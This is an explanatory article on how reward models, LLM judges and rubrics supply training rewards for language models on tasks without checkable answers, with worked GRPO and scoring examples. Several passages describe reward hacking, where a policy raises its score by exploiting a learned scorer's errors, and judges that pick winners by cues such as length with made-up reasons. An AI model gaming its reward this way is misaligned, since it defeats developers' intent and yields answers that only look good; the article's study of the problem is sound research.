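# Reward models for training language models on tasks without checkable answers

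## Training by reward when no answer can be checked

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that further training can make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers train by reward after the language model has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Prediction alone does not make a model useful. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* describes two of the usual problems. A model that has learned what a person would probably write may make up facts where it is unsure, and it will write badly if the people it learned from did. In training by reward, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards the better-rated answers.

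A few lines of code can score a model's answer to an arithmetic question by comparing it with the right one. But nobody can write such code for much of what people ask, so the score has to come from another model.

### Which tasks have checkable answers

A task is non-verifiable if no rule, test or answer key can mark an answer right or wrong. Advice, essays, stories and most open-ended instructions are non-verifiable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates what OpenAI's customers were typing into its models with the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Many different lists would be good answers, and no answer key contains them all. Two sensible readers may also rank the same two lists differently. By contrast, "What is 17 × 24?" has one answer, 408, and a program can check for it.

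Non-verifiable tasks still have standards. A program can count whether the list has five items, and a list of five gardening tips is plainly a bad answer. But an answer can meet some of the demands in a prompt and miss others, which is why *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls a plain right-or-wrong reward too coarse for many instructions. Nor are such prompts a fringe. In the data that Ouyang and colleagues collected, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of prompts, against about 18% for classification and question answering. (The figures predate coding agents, and the mix has surely moved since.)

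There is also a middle case, where a definite answer exists but a rule has trouble recognising it. *TinyV* (2025), a study of wrongly rejected maths answers, describes a model whose answer was rejected because it wrote f(x)=2x and the answer key had extra spaces. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the reliability of widely used checkers varies by 41 points, mostly because of how they handle white space. The problem is worse outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a test on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had deemed correct. A rule-based checker agreed on 22.2% of them, and a language model built for checking agreed on 78.7%. Gemini's own mistakes affect both figures, but they probably don't explain such a wide gap.

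A model that checks answers accepts more answers than a rule does, sometimes too many. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that whether 1 + 3.14 counts as the same answer as 1 + π may depend on what the question asked for.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, therefore describe a spectrum from mathematics and code, through loosely structured questions from many subjects, to creative writing and dialogue. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, make a sharper distinction. They call the middle cases "hard-to-verify" but still count them as verifiable, because an objective standard of correctness exists. This distinction is more useful here, because better software would accept f(x)=2x, but no software could find the correct list of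 career ideas when no such list exists.

### What the training maximises

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary. The language model in training is the policy. For each prompt the policy produces one or more sample answers, or rollouts, and each rollout receives a number, the reward. The standard objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is a rollout, and r(x, y) is the rollout's reward. E is the average over prompts and rollouts. The policy π assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

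The training program estimates the KL term by dividing each rollout's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, taking the logarithm, and averaging over rollouts. If the policy has become four times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, the logarithm is about 1.39, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for that answer is about 0.14. The shift toward that answer improves the training objective only if the answer's reward exceeds that of the alternatives by more than 0.14.

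The KL penalty is needed because a learned scorer only approximates what developers want. OpenAI's summarisation team trained a scorer on human choices between summaries, trained policies against it with different values of β, and had people judge the results. Some optimisation improved the summaries, but past a point, more made them worse. This is a case of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of giving better answers. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the scorer is more likely to be accurate.

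### Rewards from human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way to train a model on tasks like career advice, where no answer can be checked. People can't score every rollout (OpenAI's summarisation runs went through a million), so they judge a smaller sample, and a reward model learns to predict how they would judge the rest.

Ouyang and colleagues used this method to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine sampled answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The team used these comparisons to train a scalar reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for an answer, with no explanation.

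The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. For each comparison in the data, the reward model then incurs the loss

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

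and training lowers the average loss. Say the reward model gives 1.5 to the list of career ideas that a labeller chose and 0.5 to the one the labeller rejected. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. Two equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the labeller's choice, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong.

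This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged, so a reward of 1.5 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point manually, at the average score of the example answers their contractors had written.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the labellers. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the PPO (proximal policy optimisation) algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the score minus the KL penalty. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

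Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group of labellers, who had contributed no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Two labellers therefore disagreed on roughly one comparison in four, whereas choosing at random would give 50% agreement. Ouyang and colleagues call these agreement rates quite high given the complexity of the task. The rates are similar to the 73% agreement among researchers in the earlier summarisation work.

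This disagreement limits how accurately any reward model can predict labellers' choices. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. If labellers choose independently and every pair is equally contentious, agreement of 72.6% implies that a perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual labeller only about 84% of the time. If instead labellers are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the others, the ceiling is about 73%, and the reward models had almost reached it. The real ceiling is presumably between these two figures.

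*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that human comparisons of answers have no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two answers are similar. It also warns about testing a model with the same labellers who trained it, because good results then show that the model fits those labellers' judgements, but not whether the judgements capture what people care about.

### Rewards from a rule

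When answers can be checked, developers don't need a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the learned r(x, y) with a verification function that gives a fixed reward if the answer passes the check and nothing otherwise.

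The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For maths problems, the policy had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the policy's code against test cases. The reward ignored the content of the policy's reasoning. This stage used no labellers, and DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in long runs. Over the course of training, the share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

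RLVR's verification function needs a reference answer or a set of tests, and a dependable way to check rollouts against it. The career prompt has neither. Rewarding rollouts for matching one good list would make little sense, since an excellent list might share no items with it. In its list of limitations, DeepSeek acknowledges that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that a reward that comes from a model becomes easier to exploit as training proceeds. For general requests, its developers went back to learned reward models.

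### How a group of scores becomes a lesson

A reward on its own does not say whether to make an answer more likely. Is 6 out of 10 good? On a hard prompt it may be the best the policy can do, and on an easy one it may be a failure. The algorithm needs a baseline, and the difference between a rollout's reward and that baseline is, roughly, its advantage. PPO gets the baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, and much of the later work on model-based rewards uses it. GRPO samples several rollouts for the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. For rollout i,

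advantage = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the career prompt and a scorer gives them 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6. The squared differences from it are 4, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.22.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | +1.63 |
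| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |
| D | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |

The algorithm raises the probability of answer A, lowers the probabilities of C and D, and limits the size of each update. Answer B scored exactly average, so it adds nothing to the update. In the basic version, every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so a good paragraph in answer C becomes less likely along with the rest of the answer.

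Now suppose all four answers receive a 6. Every difference from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. To avoid dividing zero by zero, implementations either set the advantages to zero or add a tiny constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantages zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, affects the policy for that prompt. The same happens whenever all four answers get the same score, whether it is high or low.

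Group-relative methods such as GRPO get no training signal from the reward when every rollout for a prompt receives the same score. On checkable tasks, this happens when the policy gets every rollout right or every rollout wrong. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual training curves can still look stable when this happens. A common remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to sample extra prompts and discard those whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. On tasks without checkable answers, the signal also disappears when a scorer gives every competent answer a 7. A useful scorer has to distinguish between answers from the same model, which may be very similar, and human labellers have the least basis for choosing between such answers.

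A learned scorer that is three points too harsh on every answer to a prompt does no damage, because the mean falls by three as well. Small random errors are more troublesome, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches any spread to the same size. If the four rewards had been 6.10, 6.00, 5.95 and 5.95, the advantages would have been exactly those in the table. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division, because a small standard deviation on very easy or very hard prompts can make training unstable. Under that variant, answer A would get an advantage of 0.10 in the near-tied group and 2 in the original one. The case for dropping the division seems even stronger when the rewards come from a model, since a gap of a twentieth of a point may be noise.

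### Who judges, and in what form

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has a language model supply the preferences or scores instead. Whitehouse and colleagues credit the idea to Bai and colleagues (2022) and Lee and colleagues (2024), and present their own method, RLLM, as a special case of RLAIF. A developer can replace the human contractors in the RLHF recipe with a model that reads two answers and picks one, and keep the same Bradley–Terry loss and KL penalty.

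That substitution changes who supplies the preferences, but it need not change the form of the reward. The two choices are easy to confuse because InstructGPT made them together, using people to supply the preferences and a scalar reward model that outputs only a number. The other common form of reward is a written judgement from a language model acting as judge, which gives reasons and then a verdict or score.

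DeepSeek-R1 shows that the source of the preferences can be chosen separately from the form of the reward. For its helpfulness reward, DeepSeek used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of answers. The model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept only the pairs with a clear average difference in score. It then trained a reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs. Like InstructGPT's, this reward model outputs a single number without a written explanation, but its training preferences came from a model instead of people.

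A judge that writes out its judgements can be trained on preferences marked by either people or models. Jia and colleagues trained a judge for creative writing that drafts principles for each case, writes a critique of two answers, and then scores each answer. During training, the judge received a reward of +1 when it scored the answer marked as preferred in the data above the other, and −1 when it did the opposite.

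Even when a judge writes out its judgement, the policy is usually trained only on a number. In RLLM, the judge writes its reasoning and then its scores, but only the scores are used to train the policy, so the reasoning can help only by improving the scores. When a judge trained on machine labels beats a scalar reward model trained on human choices, the advantage may come from the written reasoning or from the labels. We can't tell which from a comparison that changed both.

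## How a language model's judgement becomes a reward

GRPO needs one number for each rollout, but a judge produces text. A developer must decide how many answers the judge sees at once and how a program turns the judge's text into numbers. These decisions change the reward even when the judge stays the same.

### What the judge reads and writes

In RLLM's runs on open-ended prompts, the judge receives the user's prompt and two answers, labelled A and B. Whitehouse and colleagues instruct it to decide which answer follows the prompt better and has higher quality, and to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes its reasoning, then gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. It puts each score between fixed markers so that a program can find it.

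If the judge keeps generating text without giving a score, the program finds nothing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger model's reasoning and scores. After this training, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for instance because the text repeated endlessly. Training the judges further with reinforcement learning cut the rate to below 1%.

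The wording of the judge's instructions can greatly affect how well its scores agree with human rankings. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared two prompts for scoring answers out of 5. One told the judge to add a point for each standard an answer met. The first point was for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the last for an expert answer tailored to the user. These scores put pairs of answers in the same order as human rankings 65.1% of the time. With the other prompt, which described the points as separate grades of quality, the same model's scores matched the human order only 26.6% of the time. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, so the second prompt probably produced many tied scores, which counted as misses.

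### Taking the expected score

Ties are a problem in training too, since GRPO provides no training signal when all the scores in a group match, and whole-number scores often match. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by using more of the information the judge produces.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. When Liu and colleagues' judge is about to print a score from 0 to 9, each of the ten digits has some probability. Instead of taking the digit that the judge prints, the training program computes the expected score

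s = Σ x · p(x)

where x runs over the ten possible scores and p(x) is the probability of each, rescaled so that the ten add up to 1.

Suppose the judge prints a 7 for each of two lists of career ideas. For the first list, it gives probability 0.1 to a 6, 0.6 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, so the expected score is 0.6 + 4.2 + 2.4 = 7.2. For the second list, it gives 0.3 to a 6, 0.6 to a 7 and 0.1 to an 8, so the expected score is 6.8. The expected scores differ by 0.4 even though the printed scores are the same.

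It is hard to know whether a gap of 0.4 reflects a real difference in quality. A reasoning judge also writes its reasoning before it gives the digit, so the probabilities reflect only the doubt that remains after that reasoning. On another run, the same judge might have reasoned its way to a 5. Averaging the scores from several runs takes more computation but accounts for this variation, which is why Yuan and colleagues scored every answer three times.

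### Scoring one answer, two or three

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time, and its score is the reward. This format takes the least compute, and the order of the answers cannot affect the result. But the judge has to place each answer on an absolute scale without seeing the alternatives. Whitehouse and colleagues scored maths rollouts this way but switched to pairwise scoring for open-ended prompts, arguing that answers without a strict standard of correctness are easier to judge side by side.

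The evidence on this is mixed. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the work on training judges that RLLM builds on, compares a pointwise and a pairwise judge trained on the same data, both from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each test pair had one right answer and one wrong one. The pairwise judge changed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and picked the right answer in both orders on only 39.1%. The pointwise judge gave tied scores on 9.4% of pairs and scored the right answer higher on 53.8%. But these pairs came from subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a wrong answer may stand out when read alone. A pointwise judge would probably tie more often when scoring two decent lists of career ideas. J1's pairwise judge also separated the scores of better and worse answers more widely, as expected from a judge that sees both.

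A pairwise judge scores two answers at a time, so the program has to combine many comparisons into one reward per rollout. RLLM does this in two ways. In the exhaustive version, the judge compares every rollout with every other, in both orders, and a rollout's reward is the average of all the scores it received. In the pivot version, the program picks one rollout at random and the judge compares each of the others only with that one, again in both orders. RLLM also has a triplet format, a small case of listwise scoring, in which the judge reads and scores three rollouts together.

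### A worked example

Suppose the policy has written four lists of career ideas, A to D. The lists make six pairs, and scoring them all takes twelve calls to the judge, two per pair. The scores below are invented.

| Pair | First-named answer shown first | First-named answer shown second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 8, B 6 | A 7, B 7 |
| A and C | A 8, C 5 | A 8, C 6 |
| A and D | A 9, D 5 | A 8, D 5 |
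| B and C | B 7, C 5 | B 6, C 6 |
| B and D | B 7, D 4 | B 6, D 5 |
| C and D | C 6, D 5 | C 5, D 6 |

This judge is somewhat biased towards whichever answer comes first. When it compares C and D, it gives the higher score to the one placed first. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias, and C and D each get 5.5 from their comparison. Each rollout's reward is the average of its six scores. The last column applies the GRPO formula, with a group mean of 6.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.15.

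| Rollout | Scores received | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 8, 8, 9, 8 | 8.0 | +1.53 |
| B | 6, 7, 7, 6, 7, 6 | 6.5 | +0.22 |
| C | 5, 6, 5, 6, 6, 5 | 5.5 | −0.65 |
| D | 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5.0 | −1.09 |

C ranks above D because it did a little better against A and B, even though the judge's direct comparison of C and D produced no winner.

Using a pivot requires only six of these twelve calls. If the program picks B as the pivot, A's reward is the average of its two scores against B, which is 7.5. In the same way, C gets 5.5 and D gets 4.5. B gets the average of all six of its own scores, 6.5. The ranking is the same as before. But if the program picks C, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 8.0, 6.5, 5.5 and 5.5, so C and D tie. A pivot saves calls, but it makes the rewards depend on a random choice.

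Liu and colleagues also tried a pairwise judge, but theirs names a winner and gives no scores. A rollout's reward is the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beats. If this judge made the choices in the table's middle column, A would get 1, B 2/3, C 1/3 and D 0. A's clear lead over B therefore counts the same as C's narrow lead over D.

The average win share within a group is always one half if every pair has one winner, however good or bad the answers are. The average reward therefore cannot show whether the policy is improving, and Liu and colleagues instead tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o. The judge also has to pick a winner even when it sees no difference between two answers. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, so they could all tie only if each won 3.5 times, which is impossible if the judge gives one verdict per pair. The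 policy always gets a training signal from such a group, even if all eight answers are equally good and the verdicts are noise.

### What the judging costs

The number of calls grows very differently in each format as the group gets larger.

| Format | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Pairwise with a pivot, both orders | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Exhaustive pairwise, both orders | 12 | 56 | 240 |
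| Triplet, one order | 4 | 56 | 560 |

For n rollouts, the numbers of judge calls are n, 2(n − 1), n(n − 1) and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. The RLLM paper gives n(n − 1)/2 for exhaustive pairwise scoring, or 28 for eight rollouts, but this counts pairs, and each pair takes two calls. Whitehouse and colleagues do not specify whether their judge saw each triplet in more than one order. Judging every triplet in all six orders would take 336 calls for eight rollouts.

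RLLM trains with eight rollouts per prompt and a batch size of 32. If that means 32 prompts, each training step needs 256 judgements with pointwise scoring and 1,792 with exhaustive pairwise scoring. At the pairwise rate, a run of 1,000 steps would need about 1.8 million judgements. A reasoning judge also uses more compute per call than a scalar reward model, because it writes several hundred tokens before giving a score.

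Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. They sampled eight rollouts per prompt, so a pairwise judge makes 3.5 times as many judgements as a pointwise one if it sees each pair once, or 7 times as many if it sees each pair in both orders. The number of calls is only a rough guide to training time, because a pairwise judge reads more per call and the policy takes the same time to write its answers in either format. The compute required kept Liu and colleagues from running larger pairwise experiments. Even pointwise training with a reasoning judge used 32 GPUs for the judge and 32 for the policy, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

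### From prompted judges to trained ones

The simplest judge is an existing language model with a suitable prompt. In their early work on RLAIF, Lee and colleagues used such a model mainly to label pairs of answers, then trained a fixed reward model on the labels. According to Yuan and colleagues, Lee's group also tried using the judge's scores directly during training, but found that this took a lot of compute because PPO requires a score for every new rollout.

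A prompted judge can be no better than the model it came from. Yuan and colleagues proposed using the same model as judge and policy, so that both would improve together. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of answering prompts and 1,630 examples of judging answers. People had ranked the answers in the judging examples but had not written justifications, so the team had a model write justifications and scores, and kept the ones that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also removed some of the examples with a score of 4, which the model gave too often.

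In each round of the self-rewarding loop, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, and the program averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair, unless they had tied. The team then trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one without needing a separate reward model. This takes relatively little compute because the judging happens before training instead of during it. The team went through the loop twice, with 3,964 pairs the first time and 6,942 the second.

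The model became a slightly better judge even though the loop added no new judging examples. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% before the loop to 80.4% and then 81.7%. This gain is small and comes from a single series of runs. One of the other four measures, the share of answers with a perfect 5 that people had also ranked highest, fell from 44.3% to 43.2% in the second round. Agreement was 65.1% without the judging examples based on human rankings, so those examples made a much larger difference than the loop. Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a later version in which the model also judges its own judgements. It also introduces a version in which the model judges individual steps of mathematical reasoning, where the original method had done poorly.

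Other researchers kept the judge separate and trained it directly on preference data. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the term generative reward model for any model that gives its reward as text, and counts the prompted judge as the most common kind. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes two versions. In the simpler one, the model reads a prompt and two answers, and its next token is a label for the better answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the next-token probability the model gives to the correct label. A scalar reward model uses the same loss, but computes the probability from the difference between the two answers' scores.

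In the second version, the judge writes out its reasoning before it names the better answer. Preference data usually record only which answer people chose, so the reasoning has to come from a stronger model or from the judge itself. In a method called STaR, the judge writes several chains of reasoning and learns from those that led to the right verdict. A variant uses DPO to train the judge on pairs of judgements.

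### Rewarding a judge for the right verdict

Judges can be trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), even when the tasks they judge have no checkable answers. For example, the quality of a list of career ideas can't be checked, but a judge's choice between lists can be compared with data that mark one as better. Several groups began training judges this way in the spring of 2025, producing models such as DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1.

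J1 reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-GRM on about 1.27 million judging examples and then used reinforcement learning on 237,000 more. This 27-billion-parameter judge scored 62.2 on PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences with questions of correctness. J1's 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6 after training on 22,000 pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the higher score partly to the quality of J1's data, but the comparison can't show this because the judges differ too much in size. J1's 8-billion-parameter judge, trained on the same data, scored only 59.8. A bigger problem for written judgements is that DeepSeek's scalar reward model, with the same number of parameters and training pairs as DeepSeek-GRM, scored 67.5 in the same table. DeepSeek-GRM reached only 65.2 even when a further model helped it combine 32 judgements.

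RM-R1 and J1 get similar results at small sizes. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 85.2 on RewardBench, another collection of answer pairs, and the smaller J1 judge scored 85.7.

J1's training data need no human labels, because the team knows which answer is better from how it made each pair. About 17,000 of the 22,000 pairs use prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. To make the worse answer, a language model writes a distorted version of the prompt and answers that instead. For the career prompt, the distorted version might ask for ways to regain enthusiasm for exercise, and the answer would be a fluent list of ideas for the wrong question. The other 5,000 pairs are maths problems, where the worse answer fails to reach the known solution.

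Training then uses GRPO, with the judge as the policy. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and each one gets a reward of 1 if it picks the better answer and 0 otherwise. Every batch contains each pair in both orders, to counter the influence of order. In a stricter variant, the judge gets the reward only if it is right in both orders. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, this raised the share of pairs it got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9% and barely reduced its accuracy in either order alone. J1's pointwise judge learns from the same pairs. It scores the two answers separately, from 0 to 10, and gets a reward of 1 if the better answer has the higher score, so nobody has to define what each score means.

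The weak point of this recipe for open-ended tasks is how it makes the pairs. They train the judge to spot an answer to the wrong question. When the judge scores a policy's rollouts, it mostly needs a different skill, choosing between two reasonable answers to the right question.

Others have varied the reward. The judge in *Think-RM* (2025) can grade how strongly it prefers an answer, on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. It earns the full reward for the exact grade and part of it for preferring the right answer with the wrong strength. Liu and colleagues' pointwise judge has to match a larger model's score s from 0 to 9. If it prints ŝ, its reward is

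1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

and it gets −1 for printing no valid score. Missing by one point still earns 0.99, and missing by three earns 0.89, so the penalty becomes serious only for large errors.

All these rewards depend on the verdict alone, so a judge can earn them with bad reasoning. If people usually preferred the longer answer in the training data, the judge could pick the longer answer every time and make up reasons afterwards. Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect in a judge that first lists criteria for a prompt, then decides which answer does better on each criterion, and finally names an overall winner. Rewarding the judge only for naming the correct winner raised its accuracy on winners from 72.75% to 74.93% but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.62% to 54.28%.

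Their remedy uses a second model, which sees the two answers and a single criterion but not the judge's overall verdict. The judge earns extra reward for each criterion on which it agrees with this second model. This extra reward, together with some guidance on how to choose criteria, raised accuracy to 76.68% for picking the winning answer and 65.75% for judging individual criteria. The second figure is less reliable because its reference judgements came from a language model's reading of human feedback. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also rewards a judge for its reasons as well as its verdict, and then uses the judge to train a policy.

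### The RLLM recipe

Like J1, RLLM trains a judge by rewarding correct judgements, but the training examples come from a different source. J1's judge learns from answers that other models wrote. Whitehouse and colleagues argue that a judge that will score only one policy should be trained on that policy's answers.

For their main experiments, they took hard maths problems and sampled 16 answers to each from the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The teacher, a much larger model called GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The team then selected 18,774 examples, with equal numbers of each label. Balance matters because if 80% of the labels were "incorrect", a judge could get 80% of the available reward by rejecting every answer.

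The judge started as Qwen3-32B. During training, it read a problem and one answer, wrote out its reasoning, and printed 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. It received a reward of 1 if its label matched the teacher's and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trained it on these rewards. In the second stage, the trained judge scored new rollouts from the policy, and GRPO trained the policy on those scores.

A judge trained this way inherits the teacher's mistakes, so the teacher's accuracy matters. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), the longer report that includes RLLM, tested GPT-OSS-120B on 168 answers on which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed. It agreed with human labels on 95% of them. This result is reassuring for mathematics, where the teacher can compare an answer with a known solution. Essays and advice have no known solution, so the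 label depends on the teacher's own judgement.

In principle, the recipe covers such tasks. The teacher would rate the policy's answers on a continuous scale, and the judge would learn to reproduce the ratings. But rewarding only an exact match looks ill-suited to this, since a judge that printed 7.1 where the teacher had given 7.2 would earn no reward. A less strict reward like Liu and colleagues' seems a better fit.

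Whitehouse and colleagues left training a judge for open-ended tasks to future work. In RLLM's instruction-following runs, an untrained Qwen3-1.7B judge used the pairwise prompt described above to score the rollouts of a policy that had started as the same model. A second set of runs paired an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with a prompted judge of the same model and size. Neither set of runs used the trained 32-billion-parameter judge.

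The win rates in the instruction-following panel of the paper's main results chart are the ones its results table gives for the prompted 1.7-billion-parameter judge, although the chart's caption names the trained 32-billion-parameter judge for all the RLLM results. Meta's web summary, *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, repeats the caption. RLLM's results on open-ended prompts are therefore evidence about a small model that judges its own kind of answers with no training as a judge. They cannot show whether the trained-judge recipe works outside mathematics and physics.

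## Rubrics and reference answers as support for the judge

RLLM's judge for open-ended prompts had only general instructions, with no description of what a good answer to each prompt would contain. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, give an example of this approach failing. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model score two Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?" from 0 to 100. It gave both 100, although one was correct and the other broke down into fragments of several languages. When the same model had to score whether each text was in Spanish and was an accurate, complete translation, it gave the correct one 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

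Those two questions were a small rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for the judge to check. Another way to help a judge is to show it a reference answer, which is a good answer to the same prompt.

### How a rubric becomes a number

The judge marks each criterion in the rubric as met or not met, and a program turns the marks into a reward:

r = Σ wₖ · 1[criterion k met] / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and 1[criterion k met] equals 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The denominator is the sum of only the positive weights, so an answer with all the merits and none of the faults gets 1. If the faults outweigh the merits, the result is negative, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets it to 0.

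Here is an invented rubric for the career prompt, applied to three answers. List A has five sensible ideas that all take months. List B has four ideas, one of which is to resign tomorrow. List C has five gardening tips.

| Criterion | Weight | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every idea is about the reader's career | 5 | met | met | not met |
| The list has five different ideas | 3 | met | not met | met |
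| The reader could start on one idea this week | 2 | not met | met | met |
| The list urges the reader to resign and ignores the risks | −4 | not met | met | not met |
| Reward | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 3/10 = 0.3 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats RLVR as a special case of training with rubrics. For a maths problem, the rubric can have a single criterion, that the final answer matches the known one, with a weight of 1. The reward is then 1 or 0, exactly as in RLVR. But only the reward calculation is the same, because deciding whether an idea is really about the reader's career still takes a judge, not just a program that compares two numbers.

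The gardening tips earn half marks because meeting the easy criteria makes up for missing the important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as an opening for reward hacking and describes a stricter method, which combines several criteria into one item and gives credit only if the answer meets them all. If the first two criteria were combined into one item worth 8, the gardening tips would drop to 0.2. But List B would drop to 0, because with four career ideas it would no longer get any credit for being about careers.

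Published formulas differ slightly. Gunjal and colleagues reword each fault as a merit, such as "The response avoids misinformation", and divide by the sum of all the weights. The three lists would then score about 0.86, 0.50 and 0.64. For any one prompt, this change only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from either formula unless the first had raised a negative reward to 0.

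### What prompt-specific rubrics add

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, each using a reference answer to each prompt. Rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy.

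The team compared the weighted sum with showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating worked better. The baseline was the same judge giving the same kind of rating after seeing only the prompt and the answer. The relative gain over this baseline was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

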